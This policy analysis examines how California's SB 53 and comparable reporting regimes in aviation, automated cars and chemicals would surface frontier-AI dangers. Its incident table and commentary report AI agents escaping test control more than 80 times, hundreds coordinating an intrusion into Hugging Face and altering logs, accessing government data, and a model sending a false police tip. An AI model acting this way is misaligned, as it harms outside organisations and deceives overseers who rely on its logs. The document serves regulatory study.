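| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | Unclear | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | No, according to Mission Local |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website | May | Unclear | Reuters reported it in September | No, according to Mission Local |
| An OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health data | June | Unclear | The press reported it on 23 September | Apparently not, as no injury is known |
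| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, by OpenAI's account | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI its own role on 21 July | No, according to the state |
| Meta's AI accessed an outside organisation's systems | Unclear | Unclear | Meta announced it by mid-September | No, according to Mission Local |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Unclear | Unclear | Officials' account reached the press on 12 October | Apparently not, as no injury is known |

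None of the six incidents became public through SB 53. In two cases the developer came forward on its own, and in the other four a victim, a journalist or a public official was involved. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out what its agents had done. The California Attorney General notes that, by OpenAI's own account, it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

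It is also hard to establish when each developer knew about an incident. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery of the Hugging Face attack to 20 July, but OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The outside investigators could not determine this because OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it was an "open question" what OpenAI knew and when.

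California's reporting form might not show whether a developer reported an incident on time. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but the form's required items, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, do not include the date of discovery. If a report arrived six weeks after an incident, an official could not tell from those items whether the developer had filed late or had discovered the incident the day before.

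The state may have heard about some of these events in confidence, since companies can also report incidents voluntarily. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders cannot tell a company with no reportable incidents from one that is ignoring the law.

### The subpoena and the lawsuit

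California has so far learned more by investigating OpenAI than by waiting for its reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and subpoenaed the company at the end of September. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law.

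In his November lawsuit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous and deliberately switched off some safeguards. He also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

The best-known figure in the case comes from the admission that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's public statement, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could leave a different impression. As IBTimes UK points out, the figure comes from the company's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been as small as an agent opening a web page it should not have been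 able to reach.

Bonta says OpenAI has refused to detail all the incidents it knows about. He describes its response to his subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also reports his office's view that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". If he is right, officials still know little about most of the 80 events despite the subpoenas, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the one they know most about.

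Bonta's two claims rest on the older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so a claim under it can rest on a breach of another statute, and the state could in principle use SB 53 as that statute. But Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation rather than SB 53's penalties, which can reach $1 million.

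If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people the company misled. Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and these remedies probably matter more.

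The older laws may be more useful to him. SB 53 relies on fines, and an argument that OpenAI should have reported the attack would contradict what another state office said in August. However, the narrow incident definition does not block every SB 53 claim, because the duty to follow a published framework and the ban on misleading statements apply even when no reportable incident has occurred.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behaviour. In a statement to the Associated Press, he pointed to its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would keep sharing information with the attorney general. In the autumn, the company had said it had also notified the affected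 organisations.

Other states have also had to ask for information. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announces a joint demand by several states. It mistakenly describes the attack as the work of an experimental model that OpenAI had "released". The agents were in an internal test, which a basic incident report would have made clear.

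### Near misses and denominators

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Most of the breaches in the table were near misses by the standard of SB 53, because the agents got into real systems and nobody was hurt. Near misses are useful evidence because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. For example, the same gap in a company's monitoring might let one agent escape a test to improve its score and another escape to do something far worse.

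A count of near misses shows that a problem exists, but not how often it occurs. Measuring that requires a denominator, such as the number of times the company ran its agents. Suppose one developer reports 80 losses of control in 10 million runs, and another reports 20 in 500,000 runs. The second developer has a quarter as many incidents, but its rate is 40 per million runs, compared with 8 per million for the first. A legislator who saw only the counts could wrongly conclude that the problem was more common at the first developer.

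The same problem affects comparisons over time. If OpenAI's agents run ten times as often next year and the company reports 400 losses of control, the count will have increased fivefold while the rate will have halved. The state could then tighten its rules in response to the higher count even though the agents had become more reliable. That might still be right, because the public bears the total harm, but officials need both figures to know whether the agents are becoming less reliable or are just being used more.

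Hours of agent activity may be a better denominator for incident rates than runs, because an agent that works for two days has many more chances to go wrong than one that answers a question in ten seconds. Dangerous tests also carry more risk than ordinary office work, so a rate based on all of a company's runs would hide a high rate in its hacking tests.

Reports also need to define what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or about 700, depending on whether the company counts attacks or agents. It is also one of the few cases with a partial denominator, the number of agents that found the message board. About 58% of those agents joined the attack, and that rate is more useful to officials than the number 700 alone. The share of all agents in the test would be lower if many never found the board.

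Incident counts also rise when companies look harder. The nonprofits suing the five companies allege that, after July, developers were reportedly investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of possible attacks and losses of control. The increase could mean that AI systems were misbehaving more often, or that companies had begun to search old logs for behaviour they had overlooked. A developer with poor monitoring might report very few incidents.

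SB 53 does not require developers to report how many runs they made, how much of that activity they monitored or how many near misses they had. The first official summary, due from January 2027, can therefore give counts of critical safety incidents without showing how common they are. If the state keeps its current threshold, the summary may also leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

### Aviation's confidential reports

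Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in American aviation can report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds. The system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning on to TWA.

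The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took it over in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can also usually avoid an FAA penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

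The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and anyone can search a database of anonymised ones. The reports are useful for finding out what goes wrong and why, but NASA warns that they cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them. Aviation officials calculate rates from mandatory accident reports and records of flight hours. Airlines must also notify accident investigators of certain dangerous events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands safely.

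American aviation therefore has both tiers that Gailmard and colleagues recommend. Their proposal is for AI systems already in use, so it would need to be extended to cover the 2026 breaches, which mostly happened during testing.

A voluntary reporting system for frontier AI would be harder to keep anonymous than the one NASA runs for pilots. Thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but only a few companies run experimental models on a large scale, so readers could often guess which one had filed a report. Employees might also fear their employer's reaction more than a regulator's, and protection from regulatory penalties, like that given to pilots who report to NASA, would not help with that.

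California's SB 53 gives companies little reason to report a near miss. It exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, but the exemption might not cover a report of something below that threshold. A company could try to rely on other protections, such as those for trade secrets. The law also doesn't bar the attorney general from using a voluntary report in a lawsuit, so a company lawyer who had read Bonta's complaint would probably advise against sending one.

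### Crash reports for automated cars

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered vehicle manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or certain driver-assistance systems, had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies originally had one day to report the more serious crashes and had to send an update ten days later. NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days in 2025.

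This threshold is much lower than SB 53's. A driverless car that damages another vehicle can trigger a report even if nobody is hurt. The threshold is also easier to apply, because a crash is a physical event that a company can usually recognise, while people may disagree about whether an AI agent has escaped control or merely misunderstood an instruction.

The order has given officials early warnings. NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software in October 2024 after companies' crash reports included four collisions in poor visibility. However, NHTSA cautions that the data are not adjusted for how many vehicles a company has on the road or how far they drive. For years, California's motor vehicle department filled part of this gap by requiring companies testing automated cars to report their annual mileage. No comparable rule requires AI developers to report how much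 they run their agents.

Companies can also leave the most important facts out of mandatory reports. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

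California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, although Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video. The department suspended Cruise's permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a further $500,000 for doing so.

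| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Crash order for automated cars | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | Manufacturers and operators, by law | Frontier developers, by law; anyone else may |
| What triggers a report | An unsafe event or a near miss | A crash while, or just after, the system was in use | Usually death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception by models |
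| Protection for those who report | Anonymity, and usually no FAA penalty for inadvertent violations | Companies can ask to keep business information confidential | Exemption from public records requests |
| What the public sees | A searchable database | Data on individual crashes, partly redacted | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| Denominator in the reports | None | None | None |

An omission like Cruise's would be easier to make under SB 53. Suppose OpenAI had been required to report the July attack and had written that agents in a test reached the internet and entered another company's systems. That would be a true, short and plain statement, but it would leave out the faked logs and the coordination among hundreds of agents, which an official would most need to know about. NHTSA found out about the dragging because there was a video of a public street and a victim in hospital.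 The most detailed record of an incident inside an AI company is usually the company's own logs, and in July the agents had altered some of those.

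## Whether a duty to disclose discourages developers from looking for danger

Cruise knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian and left this out of its report. A company can also avoid reporting a danger by never finding out about it. If a law makes bad test results damaging to companies, they may run fewer tests, and officials could know less than they did before the law. Economists have analysed this problem since at least the 1980s, and the American chemical industry has worked under a similar reporting duty for almost 50 years.

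### The economic argument

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, imagine many companies that each sell a different product. At first no company knows how much harm its product will cause, but each can pay for a test that reveals it. Customers cannot run the test.

If disclosure is voluntary, a company that tests will publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. Under a disclosure law it has to publish either result, so a test is worth less to the company and fewer companies pay for one. The law also makes silence less suspicious. Without it, customers suspect a silent company of hiding something, and the company loses sales. If the law works, they assume a silent company hasn't tested, so the company has less reason to test to clear its name.

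Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A disclosure law ensures that customers learn all the bad news companies have, but more companies test when disclosure is voluntary, so customers see more good news and buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple rule for when each system is better, but they showed that if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test under a disclosure law is worth only half as much to the company as to society, so companies will test too little.

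Other economists reached different conclusions from different assumptions. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that sellers would test and publish the results unless the law made disclosure mandatory. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that sellers should have to disclose. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that a disclosure duty is no longer ideal if owners already know more than buyers before they investigate. AI developers are in this position because they have seen a model's training and earlier versions before they decide whether to test it for a particular danger.

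### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A developer can pay 1 to test a new model for a certain danger, with a 30% chance of finding it. A clean result is worth 3 to the company because it reassures customers and officials. Knowing about a danger in time to fix it is worth 2.

If the company may keep a bad result quiet, its expected gain from testing is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 = 1.7, so it runs the test. If it must disclose a bad result, at a cost of 8 in lost sales, lawsuits and unwelcome attention, its expected gain falls by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to −0.7, so it does not test. Officials then learn nothing, the company loses its chance to fix the danger, and the public is less safe than it would have been with a secret test.

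The duty most discourages testing of the models most likely to be dangerous. If p is the chance that the test finds a danger, the expected gain from testing under the duty is 2 − 9p, which is positive only when p is below about 22%. The company would still test models that are probably harmless, so the published record would consist mostly of clean results.

A legislature can keep a disclosure duty from discouraging testing by penalising companies that don't test or by making disclosure less costly. In the example, either a penalty above 0.7 or protection that cuts the cost of disclosure below about 5.7 is enough.

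| Rule | Expected result of testing | Expected result of not testing | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| May keep bad results quiet | 1.7 | 0 | Tests, and hides any danger |
| Must disclose, at a cost of 8 | −0.7 | 0 | Does not test |
| Must disclose at a cost of 8; penalty of 1 for not testing | −0.7 | −1 | Tests and discloses |
| Must disclose; protection cuts the cost to 5 | 0.2 | 0 | Tests and discloses |

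No fine for hiding results would make this company both test and disclose. If the expected fine is below about 5.7, the company tests and hides any danger it finds. Above that, it stops testing, because hiding is too risky and disclosure still costs too much. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) finds the same trade-off in a more general model, where stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from looking for information. The best policy may therefore tolerate some selective reporting. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) even describes a seller who discloses less often as the damages for staying silent rise, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay a silent seller more.

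### Testing duties and safe harbours

Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should require disclosure as well. Real testing rules are much narrower. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but they don't have to test them for a heavier one or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to check whether the smoke is toxic.

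An AI developer that had to test for biological risk could similarly choose an easy test. *Test Design* examines markets in which sellers choose what information to provide, and finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. A planner could improve the result by raising the passing standard. A testing duty for AI would therefore probably need a minimum standard, which again raises the problem of choosing tests that will not soon be obsolete.

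The other remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some consequences if it does what the rule asks. A state could keep test results confidential, or promise not to use them as evidence in a lawsuit but still sue using evidence from elsewhere. NASA's reporting system for pilots combines both kinds of protection. But outside experts and competitors can't use confidential results, and a very generous safe harbour could let a company escape responsibility for a danger by reporting it.

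*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) proposes a way to make reporting more attractive. Developers would send commercially sensitive details only to governments, but would share information about risks and safeguards with each other and with independent experts. Only developers that contributed would receive what the others had shared, a reward that SB 53 does not offer. In the worked example, the company would choose to test as long as this information was worth more than 0.7 to it.

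### Whether silence counts against a company

In the example, a company loses nothing by not testing. If its silence made customers or officials distrust it, and it lost more than 0.7 as a result, it would test even under the disclosure duty.

The economist Sanford Grossman argued in 1981 that customers' suspicion could make companies disclose everything without a law requiring it. If customers know that every company has tested its product, the companies with the safest products publish their results, and customers think worse of the companies that haven't. The next safest companies then publish too, and this continues until only the most dangerous product has no published result.

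Polinsky and Shavell explain that this process can stop early if some companies have not tested, because customers cannot tell whether a silent company is ignorant or hiding its results. Suppose products' harms are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half of the companies have tested. Customers will then treat a silent company's product as having a harm of about 59, so a company that has found a harm of 80 does better by staying silent. The worst 41% of the companies that tested hide their results for this reason. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that even a small share of customers who always assume a product is safe weakens the incentive to disclose.

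Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index had published the results of risk tests when they released their main model, so a missing result does not make a company stand out. The harms that SB 53 covers would also mostly fall on people who never bought the model. A business that wants help with its accounts has little reason to care how well a model answers questions about viruses. Any penalty for not publishing results probably has to come from officials, investors, journalists or watchdogs such as the Midas Project, which criticised OpenAI for publishing no assessment of loss of control.

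For the same reason, an AI company may lose fewer sales by disclosing a danger than a maker of toxic mattresses would. Some customers even take a High rating for cybersecurity as a sign that the model is good at its job, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with such a rating. Evidence that a model deceives its developers doesn't attract customers in this way. If disclosure laws discourage testing, they will probably discourage tests for deception and loss of control more than tests of technical skill. OpenAI's missing assessment would fit this pattern, but the company also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, so it may have lacked a test that it trusted.

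### Other reasons to test

The example leaves out some reasons frontier developers have to test. Engineers need to know whether a model works and whether its safeguards hold, and a test usually costs little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent training a leading model. A company may also want to find a danger before a customer or a thief does. The example sets the value of finding a danger early at 2. If it were more than about 4.3, the company would test despite the disclosure duty.

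Legal liability can raise that value. Polinsky and Shavell compare two rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers know they will be compensated, so they do not care about the risk, and a disclosure requirement makes no difference to the company. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless. Customers bear any harm caused by a careful company's product, so the disclosure duty discourages testing as before.

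Courts have barely begun to decide who is liable for harm caused by AI agents, and a catastrophe could cost more than a company is worth. Knowing about a danger can also increase a company's legal exposure. In its lawsuit, for example, California uses OpenAI's own admission of more than 80 losses of control. A cautious company lawyer could conclude that it is legally safer not to count such incidents.

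Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, argue the opposite. They say mandatory reporting of safety tests could discourage developers from sacrificing safety for speed, because outsiders could check their claims and less cautious companies would have to invest more. This could happen if the public and officials expect a result from every company and react badly when one is missing. Neither Kolt and colleagues nor the economists measured how AI developers behave.

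### The chemicals rule

Since 1 January 1977, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has required American chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. It does not require them to look for that information. Undark (2020) reports that manufacturers still had no legal obligation to test the toxicity of their own chemicals, and that more than 40,000 chemicals on sale in the United States were largely unanalysed.

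The EPA could order tests, but in almost 30 years it did so for fewer than 200 chemicals. Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* (2004) points out that the law also excuses companies from studying the harmful effects of most of their activities. The Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public* summarises her conclusion that companies with a lot at stake resist producing incriminating information and pay to discredit public research.

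However, the reporting duty may not have caused the lack of testing. Companies were not required to test, tests cost money, and a bad result could be used against them in court even without section 8(e).

A dispute around 1990 gives more direct evidence. The EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) records complaints from companies that the agency's very high fines discouraged them from searching their files for old studies they should have reported. The companies had a reason to say this, since they wanted lower fines, but the EPA took the complaint seriously enough to offer them a deal. A company that agreed to search its files would pay $15,000 for each unreported study involving effects on people and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million, and would face no further civil penalty for reporting those studies late. The EPA warned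 companies that stayed out that it would actively pursue violations.

The $1 million cap gave companies with the most unreported studies a good reason to report everything. A company would reach the cap with 167 unreported animal studies and pay nothing for any beyond that. According to EPA (2015), the agency also let companies with many records ask for extensions and urged them to send studies as they found them.

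By 1996 the programme had led to settlements with 123 companies, according to the EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request*. This suggests that predictable, limited fines can persuade companies to look for evidence they already have. It is weaker evidence that such fines encourage new tests, because the programme covered only existing studies.

The same EPA statement contains evidence on both sides. The agency received 25,222 initial reports between 1977 and December 2025, and it estimates about 552 a year, from only 35 companies. Nearly all the reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because these can afford the toxicity tests that produce most of them, so a company that never tests has little to report. But many companies told the EPA that they had responded to their reported findings by warning workers, changing production or starting further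 studies. The EPA was asking for permission to keep collecting the reports, so it had an interest in describing their benefits.

Instead of skipping tests or hiding results, some companies explained bad results away. In 1991 the EPA complained that some were wrongly discounting serious findings after weighing them against other evidence. It listed results that companies should consider reporting at once without further evaluation, such as a significant increase in tumours in an animal study. It also told companies not to dismiss serious effects of a chemical still under development on the belief that nobody was exposed to it.

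AI regulators could copy this approach. They could list observations that a developer must report, such as an agent switching off its monitoring or reaching the internet from a closed test, instead of asking the developer whether an event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The rule could also cover unreleased models. Developers might then skip the tests most likely to produce such observations, so a list would work best with a testing duty or a safe harbour.

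Chemical companies have sometimes tested for other reasons. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects* describes an industry commitment that replaced a schedule under which the tests would have taken about 50 years. One of the group's lawyers said the agreement was faster than anything lawyers could have forced. The group supported the programme, and the companies had promised tests rather than completed them, but the commitment shows that public pressure can lead to testing even when the law does not require it.

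### Whether SB 53 requires any tests

Like section 8(e), SB 53 does not directly require a developer to test anything. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The required reports cover only assessments a developer has made, so a developer that has made none has nothing to summarise.

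The duty to follow the framework can indirectly require testing. A company that promises to test every new model for biological risk breaks the law if it skips the test, but it can avoid this obligation by promising less.

The fine for a broken promise may also be too small. During the legislative process, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. If a test cost $1 million, the developer in the worked example would skip it unless it expected to pay more than $700,000 in fines. The state would need to catch more than 70% of skipped tests and win the maximum fine each time. If the test cost $10 million, a single fine could never be large enough to make the developer run it.

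California has done more to reduce the burden of disclosure. Legislators allowed summaries and redactions, dropped an earlier requirement to publish assessments of internally used models, and exempted statements from the ban on misleading claims if they were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. These changes reduced what the public learns, but they may have kept some companies testing. The attorney general can still use a bad result in a lawsuit, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the EPA's fixed fines for companies that search their old records.

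The European Union uses both remedies. It requires developers to test the most capable models, under threat of much larger fines, and keeps most of the results confidential. A developer that sells a model in Europe therefore has a legal reason to test it, whatever California does.

### What developers have done since the laws began

No published study appears to have measured whether disclosure laws have made AI developers test more or less. SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months, and New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect.

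Individual cases do not show a sharp drop in testing. In 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, so SB 53 did not stop it from finding and publishing unwelcome results. But OpenAI had published such ratings before the law, and nobody outside the company knows which tests it considered and decided not to run.

There is more evidence that companies changed their documents. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote separate frameworks for the law, which affect what they promise and how they label results but do not show that they ran fewer tests. Holden Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, which is closer to the economists' argument. But that pressure came from a voluntary promise to pause, so a company can give itself a reason to avoid bad results without any disclosure law.

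The number of published results would be a poor measure of whether a duty to disclose discourages testing. Suppose developers ran ten risk tests on each model and published four before a disclosure law, then ran seven and published all seven after it. Published results would have risen by 75% while testing fell by 30%. The 2025 transparency index does not record how many tests companies ran in private.

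Even with complete records, researchers would struggle to isolate the effect of SB 53. It covers only a handful of companies, whose models became much more capable during 2026. The European duties began a few months before SB 53 took effect, and the attack on Hugging Face gave every developer a new reason to look for problems. Researchers would learn more from a list of the tests each company planned, ran and abandoned, with dates and reasons. Embedded evaluators might compile this list, and a regulator could ask for it without deciding which tests are best.

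## What the rules leave unobserved

Even if every developer tested its models thoroughly and reported honestly, officials would still miss some dangers, for four reasons. The law may not apply to the developer. It may apply, but nobody collects the relevant information, such as how many times a company ran its agents. A company or state office may have the information but keep it confidential. And nobody can know some things before harm occurs, such as whether a criminal will use a model in a way its testers never thought of.

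Legislators need to know why evidence is missing before they can fix the gap. Publishing more of the reports that companies file would reveal nothing about a company that files none, and extending the law to more companies would add little if those companies measure nothing.

The table shows what officials or the public would learn about five ways in which AI could cause harm.

| Route to harm | California | New York and Illinois, from 2027 | European Union |
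|---|---|---|---|
| A small company publishes a capable open-weight model | Basic facts and serious incidents, if training took more than 10^26 operations | Same | Test results and incidents, if the model counts as a systemic risk |
| A model is still in training | The company's general framework, if the company is large | Same, plus the company's name on a register | Notice that the model has passed the threshold or will pass it |
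| The developer is abroad | The same duties on paper, but they are hard to enforce | In New York, the same if the company develops, deploys or operates the model partly there | The same duties, if the model is on the European market |
| Many small events add up to a large harm | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Some individual deaths and serious injuries |
| AI takes over research inside a company | Confidential summaries of any risk assessments | Same | Little before release |

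### Small and foreign developers

Under SB 53, a start-up with $50 million in revenue can publish the weights of a very capable model without disclosing whether it tested for dangerous capabilities. The act counts publishing weights as deployment, so the start-up must publish basic facts about the model if training took more than 10^26 operations. If training took fewer, the act requires nothing of it. The legislature wrote in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

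The start-up must report a critical safety incident only after discovering it, and it may never learn what people do with a model they run on their own computers. A company that downloads the model and removes its safeguards probably does not count as a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself used.

Thresholds based on training compute also miss more models as developers need less computing for the same ability. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and a company first reaches a dangerous ability with 2 × 10^26 operations. A year later, another company could reach it with about 6.7 × 10^25, below the American threshold. After about two years and nine months, it would take fewer than 10^25 operations, the level above which the European Union presumes systemic risk. In *Governing AI Beyond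 the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects more companies to reach the frontier if progress depends less on very large training runs. Regulators could then no longer rely on watching a few well-known companies.

Large developers' disclosures can partly make up for this. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by nine months (an invented figure), officials who read about a dangerous ability in a system card published in January would know that anyone may be able to download a similar model by October. With a three-month lag, they would have only until April, which is too little time to pass most laws. Officials would learn of the ability earlier if companies reported on models before release. A developer that had used the model internally for six months could have given 15 months' notice instead of nine. SB 53 does not require anyone to measure the lag, and the confidential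 summaries on internal use need not include capability scores.

Officials may not know which companies the law covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one. Yet Anthropic had published a framework for the law a month earlier. It may have passed the threshold without saying so, or chosen to comply before it had to. SB 53 does not require companies to disclose how much computing power they used, and California has no register like New York's. The Department of Technology's yearly review of the definitions could address this gap, because it must consider whether outsiders can verify a company's status.

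Foreign developers are harder to observe. SB 53 does not say where a developer must be based, but California's attorney general has little power over a laboratory with no staff, customers or assets in the United States, even if Californians can download its model. The European Union has more influence over companies that want to sell there, but a laboratory that keeps its model at home could escape all four regimes. Governments can learn something about such a laboratory without its cooperation, because very large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which officials can try to track. This method would become less useful if dangerous models could be made with smaller runs.

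### Models in training

Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a sufficiently large training run, but the model may not yet count as a frontier model. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, it would not require the company to report a critical safety incident if the model escaped its control after 6 × 10^25 operations and injured someone. A court might reject that reading, since the company was already subject to the law.

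The quarterly summaries may not cover this period either, because they concern "internal use", which SB 53 does not define. A company could argue that a model still in training is not yet in use. The European Commission should at least know from the developer's notice that the model exists.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This monitoring would produce evidence that some companies may not collect now, but officials would see it only if the amended law also required companies to report it.

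### Harm spread over many small events

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk counts only damage from a single incident. If criminals used a model in 400 separate frauds and stole $5 million each time, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the definition's threshold, but it would not qualify. LawAI argues that, for the same reason, a model that threatened hundreds of lives through different channels and at different times might never count as a catastrophic risk. The definition also leaves out cyberattacks and thefts that a person directs, however large.

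Other harms are outside the definition. CalMatters reports criticism that the law omits disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage, and does not cover systems governments use to profile people or score them for benefits.

European rules would reveal a little more, because companies that signed the Code of Practice must report individual deaths and serious harm to health. The AI Office could combine these reports and notice a pattern. But someone first has to connect each event to a model, and the customer and their questions may have looked ordinary to the developer.

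Even complete public statistics might not reveal harm from AI. If a state normally records 10,000 cases of a certain fraud each year, and the cases are independent, the total will commonly vary by about 100 in either direction by chance. An extra 60 cases due to AI would be hard to distinguish from that variation. An extra 500 would probably be noticeable, but only after they had happened, and the total would not show that AI was the cause. Police forces and banks could produce better evidence on this than any AI developer if they asked victims about AI.

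### Automated research inside a laboratory

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will have to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and development and may cause an explosion in capabilities. Much of this could happen before a company releases anything. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but it doesn't require the developer to report how much of its research AI is doing.

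The last stages of automation may matter most. Suppose AI does its share of the research almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 95%, 20 times. These speeds are upper limits, because real research has other bottlenecks, such as the time experiments take. Still, two reports that AI does "most of our research" could describe very different situations.

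Under New York's guidance, about four months could pass between an assessment and the quarterly summary that reports it. In that time a company might go from 90% to 95%.

In November 2026 an expert panel that advised Governor Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This figure should be easier to define and check than an estimate of how much faster research has become. However, it doesn't measure how much progress the computing produces, and a company could label the same work differently. The panel's recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could hardly use that power without a measurement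 of this kind. None of the recommendations is law yet.

### What an absence of reports means

A lack of incident reports from a company is evidence that nothing happened only to the extent that a real incident would have produced a report. In an example with invented numbers, officials initially believe there is a 10% chance that a company has had a serious incident this year. The table shows what they should believe if the company sends no reports all year.

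| Company | Chance that a real incident leads to a report | Chance of an incident, given no report |
|---|---|---|
| Not covered by the law | 0% | 10% |
| Covered; notices 60% of incidents and reports 80% of those | 48% | 5.5% |
| Covered; monitors closely and almost always reports | 95% | 0.6% |

A regulator can learn nothing from an uncovered company's silence, but silence from a company known to monitor all its agents is quite reassuring. However, the regulator cannot tell from SB 53's reports which companies have such monitoring.

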